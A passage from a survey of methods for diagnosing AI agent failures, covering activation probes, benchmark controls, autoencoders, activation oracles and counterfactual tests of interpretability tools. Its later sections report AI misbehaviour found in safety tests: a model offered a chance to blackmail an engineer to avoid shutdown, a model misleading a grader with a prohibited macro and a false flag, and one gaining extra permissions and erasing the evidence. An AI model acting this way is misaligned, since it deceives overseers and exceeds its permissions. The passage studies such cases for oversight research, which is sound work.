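| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
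| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

The probe beat the best prompt for every model on both sets. But five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic also read the logs without a probe, and the best of them beat the probes. The five found 42.9% to 52.4% of the failing steps in short logs, where GPT-5.6 Terra did best, and 25.0% to 39.3% in long ones, where Claude Opus 4.8 did best. Qwen 7B's probe scored within these ranges. Someone who can send the log to a frontier model would gain no accuracy by using the small model's activations.

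The test sets are small. The scores on long logs are all multiples of 3.57 points, which implies 28 logs, and the scores on short logs imply 63. On the long logs, Opus 4.8 was right 11 times, Qwen 7B's probe 8 times and Qwen 7B's best prompt twice. The study reports an average of 29 steps for the long logs, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report an average of 52 for the full set, so the study may have left out some of the longest and hardest logs.

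### Grafting

The mechanistic study calls the difference between its probe and prompt scores a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. On this view, the model's activations contain information that identifies the failing step, but the model doesn't use it when it answers. Grafting is meant to close the gap by linking two groups of attention heads.

1. The researchers look for locator heads, which attend to the failing step just before the model answers. For each head, they add up the attention on each step and note the step with the largest total. They keep at most five of the heads that most often pick the labelled step in the training logs.
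2. They look for writer heads, which help produce the answer. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so they can calculate how much each one directly contributes to the logit of a given step number. They keep at most five of the heads that add most to the number the model gives, whether or not it is correct.
3. On a new log, they take the step that the largest number of locator heads pick, and change the writer heads' output to favour that step's number.

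The change to each writer head is

z ← z + β (‖z_all‖ / ‖v‖) v,  with v = W_Oᵀ r

where z is the head's output vector and z_all is the combined output of all the heads in its layer. W_O is the matrix that carries the head's output into the residual stream. The vector r is the direction that separates the chosen step's number from the other step numbers, and β sets the strength of the push. If three of five locator heads attended most to the shop agent's query, the graft would push the model towards giving the query's number.

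Grafting beat the best prompt in all 14 comparisons, though for Qwen 7B on long logs it got three answers right instead of two. It usually scored below the probe. It beat the probe three times, twice with Qwen 0.5B and once with Gemma 1B, each time by a single log.

With a large enough β, the model would output whatever the locator heads had picked. The study doesn't report how often that pick is correct on its own, so grafting may have no advantage over reading the heads directly. Grafting needs no label for the new log, but the study used labels to choose the locator heads.

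### How far the step number goes

Failing steps aren't spread evenly through the Who&When logs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) picked the step number that was most often the failing step in half of the logs and tested it as a fixed guess on the other half, averaging over 2,000 random splits. Always guessing the second step was right 26.0% of the time on short logs, and the best fixed guess was right 13.4% of the time on long logs.

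Even with their best prompts, all seven small models scored below 26.0% on the short logs, which is worse than always guessing the second step without reading the log. GPT-4o's best result in Zhang and colleagues' original tests, 25.5%, was also slightly worse than that guess. These weak prompt scores exaggerate the gap between the information in a model's activations and the answers it gives. Qwen 7B's probe beat its best prompt by 33 points on short logs, but it would beat the second-step guess by 22. On long logs, its lead shrinks from 21 points to 15, or about four logs.

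The probe may rely partly on the step number, since its training rewards this and a model's activations usually carry information about position. Grafting has the same weakness, because a head that always attended to the second step would count as fairly good at locating the failing step. The mechanistic study includes neither a rule that uses only step position nor a classifier trained on words, so it can't show how much of the probes' accuracy requires information beyond position and wording.

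The paper also doesn't say which data the researchers used to choose the layer whose score they report. If they picked the layer that did best on the test logs, luck inflated the score. For example, if ten probes each had a true accuracy of 20% and made independent errors, the best one would score about 32% on 28 logs. Probes from neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation could be smaller.

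Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues avoided this problem in a similar test. They trained a logistic probe on a fifth of the Who&When logs and chose its layer by cross-validation, leaving out one training log at a time. The probe used the average activation over all of a step's tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B as the reading model, it found 43.9% of failing steps in short logs and 20.7% in long ones. With this more careful layer selection, the probe still beat the position rule clearly on short logs and modestly on long ones.

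The same model, Qwen3.5-9B, did nearly as well as the probe when better instructions broke the task into smaller questions. With ErrorProbe, which works backwards from symptoms, it reached 39.7% on short logs and 21.8% on long ones. Much of the gap between prompting and the probe in the mechanistic study may therefore come from weak prompts, and from training the probe on labelled examples while the prompts contained none.

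### Four tests for a benchmark

A classifier can beat a position rule without detecting errors if some feature of the text happens to mark the labelled step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) proposes four tests for such surface cues and applies them to three benchmarks.

Xu and Gao's first test, input restriction, gives a classifier only part of the log. Who&When Pro creates most of its failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to make it err there, then letting the run continue. Two of its text systems, smolagents and ALFAgent, which plays a text game, record the agent's reasoning. Xu and Gao trained a logistic classifier on weighted counts of the words and word pairs in each step's reasoning. The classifier was not given the task and did not compare steps, yet it picked the labelled step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 smolagents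 runs. GPT-4.1, given whole logs, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

In ALFAgent, the classifier gave high weights to ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now". Some errors are also obvious from the step alone. In one run, the agent has to put a cellphone in a desk and reasons that a CD will do because both are small handheld media devices. Xu and Gao can't distinguish cases like this from traces that the injection left in the wording. Either way, a classifier can get a high score on these runs without checking one step against another.

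The second test, cue following, moves a cue while leaving the error in place. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning stops at the injected error. Xu and Gao trained two Qwen models to name the failing step from the full log, and both were correct on at least 99.7% of held-out runs. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning about the task to the steps after the error. The trained models lost between 31 and 99 points of accuracy, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9. A probe trained on the same labels could easily learn the same shortcut of looking for where the reasoning stops, although Xu and Gao didn't train one on these runs.

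The third test, residual accuracy, measures how well a judge does on the logs that a cue-based classifier gets wrong. On the benchmark AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word-count classifier each found 82 of 163 errors. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, so their equal scores reflect different abilities.

The fourth test, aggregation, recalculates the scores with another metric or another mix of failures. Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents in a conversation were at fault, uses a metric that gives partial credit. Under this metric, blaming every agent scores 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only a fully correct set of names counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

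### Injected and natural errors

The mix of failures matters most on AFTraj, where Xu and Gao also tested a probe. Its test set contains 108 injected errors and 55 natural ones, which agents made without interference. Each method reads the log turn by turn and must name the right turn when it first raises an alarm. The probe uses Qwen3-8B's layer 16 activation at the last token read so far. Xu and Gao trained it on 1,264 logs from other tasks and used another 549 to choose the layer from six candidates.

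| Method | Injected errors | Natural errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from the current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

Always naming the fourth turn would score 25.8% overall. The probe has the highest overall score, but only because two thirds of the test errors are injected. If the injected share fell below about 63%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would score higher. The uncertainty range for that threshold is 38% to 92%, so this test isn't enough to rank the two reliably.

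The table includes Qwen3-8B both as a text judge and with a probe on its activations. On natural errors, the prompted model identified the right turn in 32 of 55 logs, while the probe did so in 17. This gap is in the opposite direction from the one in the mechanistic study. Developers mostly diagnose natural errors, so this result is more relevant to practice than the total.

The probe's weakness on natural errors has more than one possible cause. Two thirds of the failed logs in its training set had injected errors, so it had fewer natural errors to learn from. The two types of error also tend to occur on different tasks, since every coding failure in the test has an injected error and most failures on agentic tasks have natural ones. On agentic tasks alone, the probe found 45.5% of the injected errors and 37.0% of the natural ones, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of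 68.

In another experiment, on 468 agentic failures, Xu and Gao trained classifiers on injected and natural errors separately. A classifier that read a turn's words found 64.2% of the injected errors, while one that saw only features such as the turn's position, its length and the speaker's role found 44.6%. On natural errors, the classifier without the words did at least as well, finding 63.1% against 58.1%. A probe that does well on natural errors may therefore have learned little beyond each turn's position and speaker.

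### Probing the model that made the error

All the probes described so far use activations from a model processing another model's log. Two studies instead probed the acting model, and in both a simple rule based on position was hard to beat, even though the acting model's activations are part of the computation that went wrong.

Naagarajan and Streif recorded the activations of customer-service agents just before each action. They measured how far each vector h lay from those in successful runs:

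distance = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the steps of successful runs, and d is the length of the vector. They guessed that the failing step was the one with the largest distance. An agent built on Llama-3.1-8B handled airline and retail tasks, and one built on Llama-3.1-70B handled airline tasks.

| Agent and task | Largest distance | Always the last step |
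|---|---|---|
| 8B, airline | 53% | 88% |
| 8B, retail | 12% | 96% |
| 70B, airline | 31% | 67% |

Most of this result is explained by how the benchmark labels failures. In a larger set of 596 failures by the 8B agent, only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In nearly all the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the benchmark labels the point where it stopped. Among failures with a confirmed harmful action, the best position rule did no better than chance. Only 38 such failures could be scored, too few to rank other methods, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the activations can locate a genuine error. The same distances were more useful for detecting that a run had failed.

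Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, labelled the failing step by how often the model could still succeed. They continued mathematics traces from two Qwen3 models several times from each of a series of intermediate points, then marked the first step from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. This measure is similar to the prefix value that Shen and colleagues measured for whole agent steps, but it marks where success becomes unlikely, regardless of where the success rate dropped most.

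The failing step usually comes 70% to 75% of the way through a trace, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the trace. On 2,289 traces from the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to point at the marked step did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs, even when a guess within two steps counted as correct. Averaging five of the probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers tested only a different kind of probe, and it scored below the rule every time.

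Flaws in the measurements may partly explain these failures. The labels are based on 4 to 16 continuations at each sampled step, and mostly only every second step was sampled, so many labels could be slightly misplaced. In about half the traces, the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier one. The acting model's activations may still contain the location of the failing step, but nobody has yet shown on these traces that a single probe can find it better than a guess based only on position in the trace.

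### Controls for a step probe

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues report unusually full controls for their own method, SOAP, which doesn't train a classifier on labelled steps. They average the reading model's activations over each step in a collection of failed logs, without using the labels, and find the main directions in which these averages vary. A step's base score S is high when its activation projects weakly onto a chosen group of these directions. SOAP then gives earlier steps some credit for suspicious later steps that attend to them:

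final score of step i = Sᵢ + γ × (attention-weighted average of S over later steps)

The constant γ controls how much credit passes back to earlier steps. This helps when a wrong click causes a series of more conspicuous failures. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found 47.6% of failing steps in short logs and 34.5% in long ones. The best text method using GPT-5 found 49.2% in short logs and 25.3% in long ones. SOAP still depends on labels, because the researchers used the same labelled logs to train the probe and to choose the layer, the directions and γ.

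Their controls show where the accuracy comes from:

| Method, with Qwen3.5-9B | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest step | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Base score, all vectors scaled to the same length | 35.5% | 23.0% |
| Base score | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| SOAP with random directions | 33.3% | 25.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Scaling the vectors removes their overall size, which may reflect something as simple as the kind of message. On long logs, this lowers the base score's accuracy by a third. Random directions, which contain nothing learned from failed logs, reach 33.3% on short logs once the researchers tune the other settings. The directions learned from failures add 14 points on short logs and 9 on long logs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instead, the gain on long logs was only about one point.

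SOAP's accuracy also varied by nearly 3 points across three random splits of the logs. It fell to 29.6% and 24.1% when the researchers used only each step's last token. The mechanistic study also used only the last token, so averaging over each step's tokens might improve its trained probes too.

A developer who trains a probe on the shop agent's failures would need controls like these:

| What else could explain a good score | Control |
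|---|---|
| Errors often occur at the same point | Fit the best fixed step and the best fixed fraction of the log on the training logs, and report the probe's gain over them |
| The wording of a step gives the label away | Train a word-count classifier on the same steps and labels |
| The probe detects long or unusual messages | Try step length and speaker role alone, and rescale the activations |
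| The researcher tried many layers | Choose the layer without the test logs, and fix in advance how large a gain would count |
| The probe recognises the task | Keep all runs of one task on the same side of the split |
| Injected errors are easier | Report natural errors separately |
| Only the probe had examples to learn from | Train or instruct a text judge with the same labelled logs |

Subhnil and colleagues show why it helps to set the required gain in advance. Their probe predicted whether a finished answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text. The difference was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 gain they had required, so they didn't count it as evidence that the probe used information beyond those features.

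Even a probe that passes all these controls has learned to reproduce labels, and many labelled steps had little effect on the chance of success when replayed. The most practical use of such a probe is to choose which steps to replay first. SOAP takes about 0.4 seconds to score a short log, compared with 6 seconds for ErrorProbe with the same model. The labelled step is among SOAP's three highest-scoring steps in 75% of short logs, but in only 43% of long logs, where a shortlist would save the most work.

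## Translating activations into words, and whether this adds to the transcript

A probe gives a score for one property that a researcher chose in advance. If nobody trained a probe to detect copying from a sample query, no probe will flag it in the shop agent's activations. Three other tools produce readable output without a new classifier for each question. A sparse autoencoder gives a list of labelled features, an activation oracle answers questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. Researchers have used these tools to find things that models never wrote down. But in a large test on naturally occurring behaviour, none of the three helped a capable reader who already had the transcript.

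### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature values f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the standard version, training chooses the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

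A feature's activation is only a number, so the feature needs a label describing what it responds to. Usually a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes a short label. When the shop agent writes its query, the most active features might have labels such as "months of the year" and "database filters". Neither label would show which date column the model was about to use. The list is also limited to concepts that the sparse autoencoder has learned, and its coverage has gaps that are hard to predict, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

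### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study and write a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question. After the copy's second layer, they add one saved activation vᵢ at each placeholder:

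hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the placeholder's own activation, and the scaling gives the added vector the same length as hᵢ. The oracles' training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the saved activations.

The oracles could then answer questions unlike those in their training. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word it had learned never to write. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

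However, a correct answer doesn't show that the acting model had worked it out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. If a researcher asks whether the shop agent confused two dates, the oracle might recover the question and the query, detect the confusion on its own and answer yes. The wording of the question also affects the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by as much as 10 points.

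### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without receiving a question. It has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them together:

1. They run ordinary text through the model and save the activation h of one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
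2. They put h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and the verbaliser writes a description z.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Using reinforcement learning, they also make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

This loop needs no labels, because it scores each reconstruction against the original activation. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be processing at a given point. The final descriptions keep the style of those texts and may keep some of their biases.

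The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage of training reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Running an NLA on a whole log takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token log would take about 5 million. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduce the compute needed by averaging activations over neighbouring tokens. They tried this on clerical tasks with a broken tool, in which Qwen3-8B sometimes invented a result and presented it as real. The descriptions of these passages included phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases became more common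 as the averaged stretch got longer, until it extended beyond the invented passage. The results varied greatly between training runs, so it's unclear how reliably NLA descriptions would reveal an agent's fabrication.

### What reconstruction error means for trust

At an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. The missing part could include the detail needed for a diagnosis, such as the choice between two date columns.

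A small reconstruction error doesn't show that the description is true either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text is enough to identify the activation. From "A quarterly report on March orders", the reconstructor might produce an activation close to the shop agent's, even though no such report exists. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the model that wrote the descriptions.

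False details are common in practice. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the descriptions claimed about the input text, general themes were right more often than names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. All these checks compare a description with the input text, so they can't verify a claim about what the model suspects or intends.

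An intervention can provide better evidence. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, and the NLA's description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. The description had therefore identified, if imperfectly, something that influenced the output.

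More training doesn't always make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds, and every score improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period or a plausible method for a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Giving the verbaliser activations from more layers and earlier tokens helped on most tests, and a short final training stage that rewarded true claims reduced the number of false ones.

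The same study shows that descriptions of activations add less for a reader that can infer more from the text. Qwen3-8B inferred an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. The descriptions can still help with diagnosis because they revealed information that Qwen had failed to report, and a model that represents a fact without using it needs a different fix from one that does not represent it.

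### An unstated suspicion of being tested

The best-known use of NLAs is to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested when it hasn't written this. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

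To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's output in each transcript. They counted the transcript if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the descriptions. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, and under 1% on real conversations.

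Nobody can observe the model's actual belief, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected in three comparisons:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations against real use | More signs of suspicion on most evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from awareness of testing | The measure rose or fell accordingly |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though some differences were within noise |

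These results support using the measure to compare conditions. They don't show how much it adds to the transcript, because a judge reading only the text might also recognise a benchmark question, or notice that a rewritten one looks more realistic. Some descriptions counted as suspicion only because they mentioned the format of SWE-bench tasks. In the steering test, the researchers had added a vector for awareness of testing to the activations that the NLA read, so part of the result may show only that the NLA could detect that vector.

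The measure also missed suspicions of being tested that the model had plainly written out. On the blackmail test, these suspicions appeared more often in the model's text than in the descriptions. Even descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as the model's degree of belief.

### Tool results and system cards

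Developers report findings of this kind in system cards, which describe a model's testing before release. In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

The log alone fits several explanations, including deliberate concealment. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed a feature for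 the tool's 92. This supports their explanation of how the model reached its answer, but is weaker evidence that it did not intend to deceive.

Other cases are harder to check. In a training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions prohibited and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True". The NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing mention another case where an early version of the same model exploited a flaw to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The descriptions called the clean-up an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases, someone reading only the actions could plausibly reach the same conclusion, so it is unclear how much the NLA contributed.

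### Looking for a chain of thought in activations

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026) tests whether NLAs can recover reasoning that a model never writes. Open-weight models had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, so they had to do any reasoning in their activations. The researchers gave the NLA the activation at the last token before the answer.

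The main results concern the 123 easiest problems. Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B each solved 45 of them.

| What the description contained | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something resembling a chain of thought | 16% | 1 of 78 | 16% | 0 of 78 |

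In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of a line through two points, and the description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But diagnosing errors requires explaining wrong answers, and the descriptions identified a convincing cause for only two of the 763 wrong answers Gemma gave across the full set of nearly 900 problems.

Even in those two cases, the descriptions may add little to the transcript. One problem asked for the least n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, and Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, an unrelated class of composite numbers whose smallest member is 561. Claude Opus easily guessed the same mistake without the description. The researchers could correct Gemma's answer by editing the mistake out of the description and steering with the resulting difference vector, but equivalent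 vectors from other problems also corrected it 17% of the time.

The descriptions may also contain invented reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten imitations reconstructed the activation as well as the real description did. The NLAs were too inaccurate to track small differences. The researchers varied the price in a question about how many cans of soup someone could buy, and the average activation across all versions was closer to the originals than the NLAs' reconstructions were.

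Some of the failures may not be due to the NLAs, since the models may have been guessing at hard problems or may not have reached an answer by the layer that the NLA read. NLAs for stronger models might also do better. But the evidence so far gives little reason to expect an open-weight NLA to explain a calculation error in an agent's log.

### CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether the three tools help explain behaviour. It counts an explanation as good if it helps predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. The system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), first samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts. Most of these come from real conversations, and about 9% come from data sets with tool calls or system prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses,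 then makes several edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one.

In one case, Gemma explained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that the range was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After Opus renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. Removing the surrounding program had almost no effect.

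The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. They also removed claims whose cause was vague, whose result did not reproduce, or whose edit changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

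A second model, the predictor, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In three versions of the test, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. Each call to the oracle asked one question about a chosen passage. Each call to the NLA or the sparse autoencoder covered up to 32 tokens. For each token, the NLA returned a description, and the sparse autoencoder returned the 15 most active features. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

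| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly misled Gemini. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target, when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out, and when they allowed more calls or tokens. It also held when Qwen wrote out its reasoning first, which raised the transcript-only score to 0.87, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. The team included developers of both activation oracles and NLAs, so inexperience with the tools is an unlikely explanation.

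### Why the tools didn't help

The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never linked the two. Among 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found a description that explicitly stated the cause for only three (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

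The tools changed Opus's predictions. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Most of the changed answers moved towards "no effect", which suggests that Opus often treated the absence of a clue as evidence that an edit wouldn't matter.

This sometimes led to the right answer. Gemma had recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for a chatbot. The NLA descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, and Opus correctly concluded that a reminder to reply in natural language would not change the recommendation.

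In a case with a tool call, however, the NLA descriptions led Opus away from the cause. A user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. Opus initially gave a 56% probability that changing this default would change Gemma's choice. The NLA descriptions referred to famous streamers, which was plausible and related to the subject, and Opus lowered its estimate to 32%. But changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

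These results contrast with earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something. Anthropic reports that in one such test, an auditing agent with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without one. A hidden motive or secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary error is often one phrase among many in the prompt, and the tool's output includes the others too.

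The information may also be missing from the activations. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell from NLA descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither better NLAs nor training beyond the first 100 rounds improved the results. An activation from one run reflects the computation for that prompt and may contain little about what the model would have done given a different prompt. Karvonen and colleagues do not rule out that better tools could extract the causal link.

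They also tested whether a model can use its own internal state to predict its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen. Llama did just as well, so Qwen showed no advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

### What the negative result leaves open

Anyone who can run the model could answer CHIVE's questions by editing the prompt, which is usually the better choice. The test matters because developers use these tools when no clean edit is available. The accompanying blog post, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), notes two ways CHIVE differs from that use. CHIVE's behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, whereas a plan to fool a grader may have a clearer internal representation. System cards also often include claims about what the model believed, and a tool might detect a belief even if it can't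 predict the effect of an edit.

One of the researchers makes a similar argument in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. The researcher accepts the result as evidence against the tools' usefulness, but not as a test of the strongest case for them, which is when experiments on behaviour are very difficult. For example, a model might avoid serious harm only because it recognises a test, and it may be impossible to make the scenario realistic enough that the model does not suspect one.

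This is a reasonable limit on the result, but claims about belief often imply a claim about cause. A system card's conclusion that a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring mainly because it suggests that the model would have refrained if it had thought the bypass illegitimate. CHIVE gives little support to that inference. Timing matters too, because a representation of deception after an action doesn't show that the model intended to deceive beforehand.

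Another defence is that people can use the tools to generate hypotheses to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this on four case studies from the NLA paper. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which predate that paper, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause proposed from the NLA's output was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the rigged calculator, it was the first guess in all 20 attempts. A capable reader can therefore often propose the same causes for a single failure, though the tools may still be useful for searching thousands of logs for unusual content.

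### What to record

Most case studies in system cards don't include the conclusion that someone would reach from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues recommend separating what the transcript shows from what only the tool shows. The easiest way is to write down a diagnosis, with a probability for each possible cause, before opening the tool. For the shop agent, the record might look like this (the findings are invented):

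| What to record | Entry for the shop agent |
|---|---|
| Visible in the transcript | The tool description contains a sample query on the order date. The agent planned to count "orders dated in March". |
| Diagnosis before using the tool | Copied the sample query, 60%; confused the two dates, 40% |
| Shown only by the tool | Descriptions at four of the five tokens before the column name mention reusing a template |
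| Not shown by the tool | No description mentions shipping |
| How the reading was made | Acting model, layer 41, five tokens chosen before reading any description |
| Errors in the output | One description mentions a quarterly report that doesn't exist |
| Diagnosis after using the tool | Copied the sample query, 75%; confused the two dates, 25% |
| Experiment | Without the sample query, the agent uses the order date in 6 of 32 continuations, compared with 30 of 32 with it |

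The fourth row doesn't show that the agent never considered the shipping date, because an NLA can easily leave out something that the activation contains. In CHIVE, the absence of something from the tool's output misled Opus. The template finding is more useful because it recurs across tokens and leads to a different prediction than the alternative does. Even so, nearly all the evidence about the cause comes from the experiment in the last row, which the researcher could have chosen from the transcript.

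## A worked diagnosis: a web agent that names buttons that do not exist

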